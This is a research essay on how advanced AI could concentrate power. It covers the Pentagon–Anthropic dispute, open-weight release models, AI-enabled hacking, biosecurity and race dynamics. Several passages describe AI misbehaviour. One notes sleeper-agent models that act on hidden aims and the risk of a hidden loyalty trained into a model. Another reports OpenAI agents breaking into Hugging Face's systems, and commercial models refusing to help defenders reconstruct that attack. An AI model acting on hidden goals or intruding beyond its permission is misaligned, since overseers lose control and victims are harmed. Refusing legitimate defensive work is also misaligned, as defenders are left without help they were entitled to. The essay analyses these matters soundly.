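Even someone who took control with good intentions would have little reason to give it up. Most people treat others reasonably well partly because they need them. A boss who bullies the staff will lose them, and a president who breaks promises can lose an election. The sole controller of advanced AI wouldn't need staff or voters, and so could safely ignore other people's disapproval. But sharing the AI would be risky, because the people who received it could use it to remove the controller or punish earlier abuses. They might also be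 less careful with it, so the controller could sincerely believe every year that it was still too early to share.

Seth Herd hopes that a group that gained lasting rule through AI would be kind. Even if Herd is right, the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives a reason to object. Pettit holds that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could not prevent it. On that view, people lose their freedom as soon as one group can overrule everyone else, however it uses that power.

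### Having fewer values in charge

A small ruling group represents only a few people's values, which has some advantages. It can agree on policy quickly, and there is less chance that somebody with real power wants to destroy everything. Suppose that one powerful person in ten would do something terrible with unchecked power. The risk then depends on both the number of rulers and how they make decisions:

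| Who holds power | Chance of something terrible |
|---|---|
| One ruler | 10% |
| Five rulers who decide by majority | Under 1% |
| Five rulers, any of whom can act alone | 41% |

Having more rulers makes the world safer if they all have to agree, but more dangerous if each can act alone. The figures hold only if the five rulers' characters are unrelated. Five founders of the same company have probably read the same books and hired the same kind of people, so their council might be little safer than a single ruler. The one-in-ten figure may also be too low for people who have seized power. Hadshar suspects that people who want power tend to lack empathy, or even to be sadistic.

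A ruling group can do a lot of damage without committing atrocities. Hadshar thinks that even a comfortable welfare state would fall well short of what people could have achieved if everyone had been represented. Rulers can also share a moral mistake. For most of history, nearly all of them accepted slavery, and much of the opposition came from slaves and from religious minorities such as the Quakers. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to lock in their values, slavery might have lasted as long as their rule. Rule by one group would have to prevent a great deal of conflict to make up for losing the chance to correct such mistakes.

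### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest real events to these scenarios are in the US government's dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance and weapons that fight without soldiers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that lawmakers hadn't foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

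On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. If the company did not agree within three days, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

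The government applied the label under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

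On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

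The dispute shows that an AI company can refuse a government, but that its refusal may achieve little. The California court found that Anthropic's restrictions on military use existed only in its contracts, and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A soldier who refuses to fire prevents a shot, but Hegseth had other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal only meant that the Pentagon would have to use another company's model.

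The Pentagon was asking for lawful uses, and none of this is evidence that anyone was planning a coup, or even mass surveillance. But a limit to lawful uses protects people only as much as the law does. The civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) told the appeals court that existing law is inadequate for AI that searches the government's huge collections of personal data.

The Pentagon's supporters also have a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic is unelected, and a company that really could veto an elected government's military decisions would hold the kind of power Forethought warns about. It would be better for a legislature to set the limits, so that they apply to every supplier and neither a company nor a minister can drop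 them alone.

### The founders' control of Anthropic

Anthropic's structure also concentrates power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. It pays no dividends, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but they would still keep control. Anthropic warns in the filing that ordinary shareholders generally can't affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

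The founders' power has limits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats, elects a majority of the board, and boards normally appoint and dismiss chief executives. The special share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes.

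This is good evidence that public shareholders couldn't restrain Anthropic's leaders, but not that the leaders plan to abuse their position. Founders of technology companies often keep control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. We also can't learn much from voting rights about Forethought's main concerns, such as who can use the unreleased models without supervision and who reads the logs. A chief executive with no shares could still order staff to train a hidden loyalty into a model if nobody was checking.

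### Speculation, institutions and rivals

Critics can fairly call all of this speculative. Forethought's scenarios are invented, and they depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2025. Some evidence for parts of them comes from researchers who have trained "sleeper agents", models with a hidden aim that they act on only when they have the chance. This shows that a hidden aim is possible, but not that it could survive several generations of models and an army's inspections. Hadshar says that if AI never improved beyond its present level, she would expect only the moderate concentration of power already seen in history. The case therefore rests mostly on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

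Another objection is that institutions adapt. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out that armies are slow to buy new technology, and that democracies let retired and unemployed people vote although they produce little. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. She also worries about delay, because an army that waits for years and then automates in a panic won't have learned how to inspect what it buys.

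Oil states provide the best historical evidence on this point. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil brings in about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a democracy. Norway might have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when it found oil, or because it never depended on oil as heavily as the others. Heavy dependence doesn't always destroy democracy, even a young one. Petroleum has paid for most of Timor-Leste's budget since soon after independence in 2002, yet the country has held competitive elections and changed governments peacefully. But its workers can still strike and its soldiers can still refuse orders, so we can't tell from this case what would happen if AI replaced both.

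The last objection is that rivals would resist. The Anthropic case offers some support for this. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and 149 former judges. Rival companies are also close in capability at present, and even open models lag the best public closed ones by only about three months. An AI company with such a small lead would struggle to overpower everyone else.

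A three-month lead would matter much more if AI were doing the research and progress were several times faster. Competition between companies also does little to restrain a president who can give orders to all of them. Rivals are still the most convincing of the three protections, because they don't have to trust the leading group's intentions. But they can resist an attempt to take power only if they have comparable AI at the time, and they wouldn't if one group had exclusive access.

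## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

If many people have comparable AI, one group will find it harder to seize power, but some people will use their AI to attack others. Whether universal access is better than concentrated control therefore depends on *u*, the chance of catastrophe under universal access, and *u* depends on how well everyone else can use AI to protect themselves. Researchers study this through the offence–defence balance, which *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes as the relative ease of attacking and defending against attacks.

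The balance between attackers and defenders can differ for each kind of attack. The same AI could make it easier to steal a hospital's records and harder to sabotage a power station. The balance can also change as both sides put in more effort, even if their efforts remain equal. Giving everyone a better model could therefore change the balance, because it multiplies the efforts of both attackers and defenders.

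### Software flaws and missiles

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a simple model of hacking. A program contains *N* flaws that nobody knows about. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, with each side searching at random and independently of the other. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only those that the defenders missed. The average number of usable flaws is

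*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

If attackers and defenders both get better tools for finding flaws, the attackers benefit until each side finds half of the flaws. Further improvements help the defenders, who eventually find everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for invasions. The Maginot Line covered only part of France's border, and in 1940 the German army went around it. A line along the whole border would have been much more than twice as useful as a line along half of it.

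The hacking model leaves out two things that matter for AI. Programmers keep writing new flaws, so defenders may never finish fixing them. But two sides with similar AI will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders because they can fix any flaw that both sides find. This is a modest argument for everyone having the same AI model. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-run effect of automated bug-hunting unclear, but expect it to favour defenders in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

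Missile attacks on a warship can favour the attacker when both sides add weapons. Suppose the ship has one interceptor for each missile, each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of working, and every missile that isn't intercepted hits the ship. On average, one missile hits if the enemy fires ten, and ten hit if it fires a hundred. The ship could in principle surround itself with a wall of interceptors, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this would work because the interceptors would interfere with each other.

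The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether defenders can cover every way in. They might manage this for software, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think they might also manage it against swarms of drones, though this is far from certain. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for others to analyse.

Even defenders who could win have to make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result about software assumes companies will invest in defence. A small town's water utility might run ten-year-old programs and employ nobody who can install a fix. If so, wide access to better AI mainly helps the people attacking the utility.

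*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses the legal scholar Swire's argument that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and programmers who learn of one can fix it. Armies, by contrast, don't publish the locations of their minefields, because outsiders have little to teach them. By the same reasoning, open weights are more likely to help defenders in fields where many outsiders can use what they learn to fix problems.

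### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology overwhelmingly favoured attackers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck, not caution.

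Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. It requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. But when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that making a bomb would be so difficult. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. A government could close its physics departments and confiscate glass, but scientists abroad would make the same discovery and pieces of glass would remain everywhere. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, and the authorities raid homes and execute people on the spot for having the wrong materials.

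Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from secretly breaking the law, and countries can't reliably work together to solve global problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade.

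Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also notes that a technology could make the world vulnerable even if it were harder to use than his glass-and-battery bomb, because fewer people need to be able to cause an incident if each one does more damage.

The hypothesis poses a problem for both sides of the dispute over access. AI that can do research would let people invent technologies much faster, and universal access would put any catastrophic one, which Bostrom calls a black ball, in everyone's hands. But the only general protection he sees is real-time surveillance of the whole world, which would give whoever ran it much of what a tyrant needs. He also suggests controlling the ingredients of particular weapons. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, so nobody else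 would need their own DNA-making machine.

### Whom restriction delays

For less extreme technologies, a lot depends on who gets them first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses a laboratory deciding how to release an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. Withholding the model delays only those who have no substitute. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, train something similar or use another country's model. Volunteers who maintain free software would use the model to fix flaws, but they may have none of these options.

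In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, acquire an adequate substitute at a rate λ_S of 0.95 per year, and defenders do so at a rate λ_D of 0.70. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. A group's chance of succeeding in the next month is the same no matter how long it has already waited.

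Commey counts early access for more than late access. The discount rate ρ is 0.35 a year, which gives access at time *t* a weight of e^(−ρ*t*). A group that gets its substitute at time *T*, and keeps it for good, has a discounted access of

∫ (from *T* to ∞) e^(−ρ*t*) d*t* = e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ

Since *T* is random, the next step is to average over its possible values. With a constant rate λ, its probability density is λe^(−λ*T*), so the average of e^(−ρ*T*) is

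∫ (from 0 to ∞) λe^(−(λ+ρ)*T*) d*T* = λ/(λ + ρ)

Dividing by ρ gives the group's expected discounted access:

λ/(ρ(λ + ρ))

For adversaries this is 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09. For defenders it is 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. The formula rises with λ, so restriction always gives more access to whichever group finds substitutes faster, which on these figures is the adversaries.

It is tempting to conclude that the laboratory should release the model, but that doesn't follow. Under restriction, adversaries do better than defenders, but they still do worse than they would after a release. Access that starts immediately is worth 1/ρ, or about 2.86, to anyone. There are also opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would never steal or build one. If they have no substitute at all, release changes each group's discounted access as follows:

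| Group | Model withheld | Model released at once | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 2.09 | 2.86 | 0.77 |
| Defenders | 1.90 | 2.86 | 0.95 |
| Opportunists | 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Release helps opportunists most, and it helps defenders a little more than it helps sophisticated adversaries. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many opportunists there are and how much harm each could do.

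Access may also be more useful to one side than the other. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. A year later, an immediate release has still added slightly more to the adversaries' expected capability (0.68) than to the defenders' (0.61).

The argument for releasing an advanced model is strongest when a hostile state already has one that is equally good. Withholding the model then takes nothing from that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The laboratory would still have to weigh the defenders' gain against misuse by opportunists and any permanent damage.

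### Four ways to release a model

Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the laboratory keeps the model on its own servers or otherwise restricts who can use it. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the public does, and AI companies have tried versions of this. Under the other two, the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards that a skilled user can remove or with hardly any restrictions.

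Each policy's score is its discounted benefits minus its discounted harms and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. The units have no meaning outside the model. All four baseline scores are negative, so the best is the one closest to zero. Commey repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of inputs and counted how often each policy scored best.

| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share of the 2,048 settings that it wins |
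|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguarded weights score far better than minimally restricted ones, even though Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards completely. In the baseline, the safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse but make defenders 13 percent less effective.

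The defender-first window gives a head start only if the chosen defenders put the model to use before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In the baseline, the best window is 1.72 years long, and Commey's formula gives defenders about a 72 percent chance of being ready in time. If defenders instead took two years on average and adversaries needed only three months to find a substitute, a one-year window would have an 11 percent chance of working, and making it longer would hardly help. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allows.

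All of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured how fast adversaries find substitutes, or how much harm opportunists would do with a given model, so the shares in the table are not probabilities that a policy is best. They depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access wins 32.3 percent of the settings with wider ranges and 7.7 percent with narrower ones. Many of the results are also very close. The defender-first window wins 642 settings, 118 of them by less than 0.01.

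How the results change with the inputs is more informative than the totals. Controlled access does better in only 2.5 percent of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2 percent in the highest quarter. Someone who expects a model to make casual users very dangerous therefore has a good reason to keep it closed, though Commey's equations can't be used to determine whether that expectation is correct.

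The equations also don't explicitly model a seizure of power. Political capture of the laboratory could count towards the one-off cost of controlled access, but the baseline sets that cost at zero, compared with 0.38 for safeguarded open weights. A defender-first window would incur part of the cost, because the laboratory keeps control during it. By Commey's formula, a cost of only 0.1 would cancel the 1.72-year window's small lead over immediate safeguarded release, making a shorter window or none the best choice. People who think control by one group is likely to end in tyranny would put the cost much higher than 0.1.

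### Hacking with AI in 2026

Most of the recent evidence about misuse by the public concerns hacking. In September Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that attackers lose little if an AI agent breaks something, whereas a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network might shut down its wards.

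At that point, however, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, we would expect this if defenders were getting close to finding most of the flaws.

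*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 24 November the NCSC had seen a marked increase since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open weights have therefore helped attackers, but so has hosted access, which resellers provide without permission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of the hacking programs.

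The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, only faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Their attacks are noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. Organisations that don't follow it used to have some protection because few people were looking for their weaknesses, but an AI agent can find a forgotten key in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

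Even that reassurance may not last. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute had planted no flaw in it. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. Installing fixes is less useful against an attacker who can find flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

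Cost is unlikely to deter many opportunists. Commey cites the institute's July estimates for running a model through a long hacking exercise. At advertised prices, the exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures cover only the use of the model, not the attacker's time or the difficulty of breaking into a real target.

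Developers can try to make an open model less useful for attack before they release it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, doubling its failure rate, but its predecessor had scored only 33 percent. One generation of general progress therefore added much more hacking ability than Moonshot removed, probably because hacking relies so heavily on ordinary programming skill.

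Removing knowledge from a model is probably harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing material. But it also makes the model less useful to defenders, who often need to understand an attack to stop it.

Refusals can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face staff wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Commey. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. This also kept sensitive records away from outside companies. Open weights helped the defenders here, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens. The attack also wasn't an example of misuse by the public, since it came mainly from an unreleased OpenAI model running with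 reduced safeguards.

### Biological weapons

A pandemic can't be undone the way a hacked system can often be restored from a backup. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study which suggests that biosecurity currently favours attackers, and adds that AI may increase their advantage. One study is weak evidence for such an important claim, but there are reasons to believe it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a weaker model. If so, giving defenders the best AI first might not protect people from such an agent.

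A cure also has to reach people. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but most of the world's population waited over a year for a first dose of any vaccine. Better AI could have saved only a few days of design work, unless it also sped up testing, manufacturing and delivery.

Research on how much AI helps an attacker has given mixed results. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent of difficult questions on laboratory work correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those who could use AI, 5.2 percent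 completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

The trial suggests that a lack of knowledge wasn't the main thing holding novices back in 2025. They also needed practical skill, which a chatbot can't easily give them. However, the models have improved a great deal since then, and trained biologists already have the practical skill, so the trial provides only limited reassurance about what a malicious expert could do with the models of December 2026.

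Defenders may do better by preventing infection than by racing to cure each new disease. Filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove many kinds of germ from indoor air, including unidentified ones. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, this is closer to building a line along the whole border. Defenders would have to install equipment in an enormous number of buildings, even if they had a better AI model.

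### What would still hold for much stronger AI

Commey's point about substitutes holds however capable the model is, so withholding a superintelligence would still delay only those who had no other way to get one. But if one laboratory were far ahead, hardly anyone would have a substitute. With λ at 0.1, an average wait of ten years for a substitute, discounted access falls to about 0.63. Restriction would then work much better against adversaries than in the baseline, as long as the lead lasted and nobody stole the weights.

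The baseline discount rate is a poor fit for permanent outcomes. At a rate of 0.35, harm in ten years counts for only 3 percent as much as the same harm today, and a permanent tyranny counts for less than three undiscounted years of tyranny. If the rate were 0.03, discounted access under restriction would be about 32.3 for adversaries and 32.0 for defenders, out of a possible 33.3. That gap would matter far less than whether either policy led to something irreversible, which Commey enters as an assumed cost.

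Stronger AI could also let opportunists do what only sophisticated adversaries can do now. Removable safeguards work in Commey's model because casual users don't remove them. If an AI could do the work of an expert, anyone might be able to ask it to strip the safeguards from another AI. Safeguarded open weights would then be little better than minimally restricted ones, which have the worst score in Commey's baseline.

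Garfinkel and Dafoe's test is whether defenders can block every route of attack, and it should remain useful however strong AI becomes. It gives some reason for optimism about software, since a superhuman AI programmer might find nearly every flaw or write programs that have none. The NCSC's findings are weaker evidence about a future with such AI, because they concern familiar weaknesses and attacks from which most victims can recover.

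However, Felix's objection that defences have to work against every kind of weapon still applies. Suppose wide access to advanced AI made all software unbreakable but also let one person in a billion make an unstoppable virus. The better software would save people a lot of money and trouble, but it would not reduce the danger from the virus.

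## How each regime affects the race to build advanced AI

Even without criminal misuse, developers could cause a catastrophe by finishing an unsafe AI for fear that someone else would finish first. This pressure on rival developers to cut safety work in order to win is called race dynamics. Its strength depends partly on who will have the AI afterwards.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

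A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of building a working AI. Staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

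*s* − Δ ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*)

which simplifies to

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3, the risk disappears because the follower has too little to gain from a reckless attempt to overtake.

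These percentages depend on the assumption that an AI built with no precautions always ends in disaster, so the comparisons are more informative than the figures. But two factors in the model are still worth checking in each regime: how far ahead the leader is, and how much the others would mind losing.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is 2, the best possible team is ahead of the worst by twice as much as any team could gain by dropping every precaution. With enmity at 1, their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

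| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the danger rises because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

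Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop its precautions, whereas a team without this information can only guess whether the race is close. The researchers acknowledge that secrecy could also damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

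That qualification matters a lot. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low compared with the profits, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, but restraint is. In between, the firms could settle into either.

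In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite result because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Real laboratories watch each other for years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the last few months before a decisive breakthrough might be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

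Developers might not stop even if the danger were great. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges the common belief that a big enough potential disaster eventually deters everyone. Waiting normally protects an investor from a bad bet, but it doesn't protect a laboratory from a rival's AI that destroys everyone, so restraint is worthwhile only if it makes the rival more likely to hold back too.

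### What players do when they fall behind

Experiments with people give some evidence of how competitors react. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests whether players respond mainly to the maximum risk from unsafe development, their own willingness to gamble or their position in the race. Players choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. After that, each further round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players can't plan around a known final round. The experiment also varied the maximum risk. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development.

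*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests leading language models on this sort of game. A safe move advances a company by 1 and costs it money, while an unsafe move advances it by 1.5 and increases the chance that it loses all its winnings at the end. The models chose more extreme policies than people did, which would be worrying if laboratories let AI advise them on how fast to develop AI.

A reckless company in these games endangers only its own winnings, so the experiments are weak evidence of how people would treat a shared catastrophe. They do suggest a problem with relying on a large lead. The leader may use it to be careful, but the companies behind may take more risks. Those risks don't matter in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because only the first AI counts. In reality, a desperate competitor could still build a dangerous AI a year after the first one, unless the winner stopped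 it.

### The prize of sole control

The prospect of sole control over advanced AI makes the race more intense, though the race ends once one group's control is secure. Forethought suggests that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. If so, everyone else stands to lose almost everything by coming second, which puts *e* close to 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory, but some governments might have that preference if the rival were a hostile dictatorship. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

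Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the prize matters. Gan's laboratories compete for commercial leadership during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also means spending longer with dangerous models. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

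*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of the benefits' value lost when they arrive a month later. π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With three laboratories, *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule slowed all the laboratories equally, none would gain or lose a place in the race, and the threshold would be only 0.25 percent a month.

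| Arrangement in Gan's model | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all laboratories | 69 months | 6% |

With three laboratories racing, the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent if the prize is only a quarter of the industry's value, and rises to 81 percent if it is three quarters. These figures treat commercial leadership as the prize, and permanent power over everyone else would be a much bigger one.

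The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three racing laboratories would use half of their computing power for research. Nobody has measured any of these values. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent, but the prize explains less of the difference. The model also assumes that safety research keeps making progress during a delay, because otherwise no laboratory would have a reason to slow down.

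A conscientious laboratory can't do much alone. When one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals still use 35 percent of their computing power for research, down from 50 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Gan makes a similar criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

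Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms move faster and less safely when they have more competitors. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they can expect to lose more than they gain from reaching AGI. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This may be why the heads of AI companies keep racing while they warn about the race and ask for rules to slow it down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about the effect of one firm's example. If a firm can convincingly commit to caution, they expect its rivals to slow down too.

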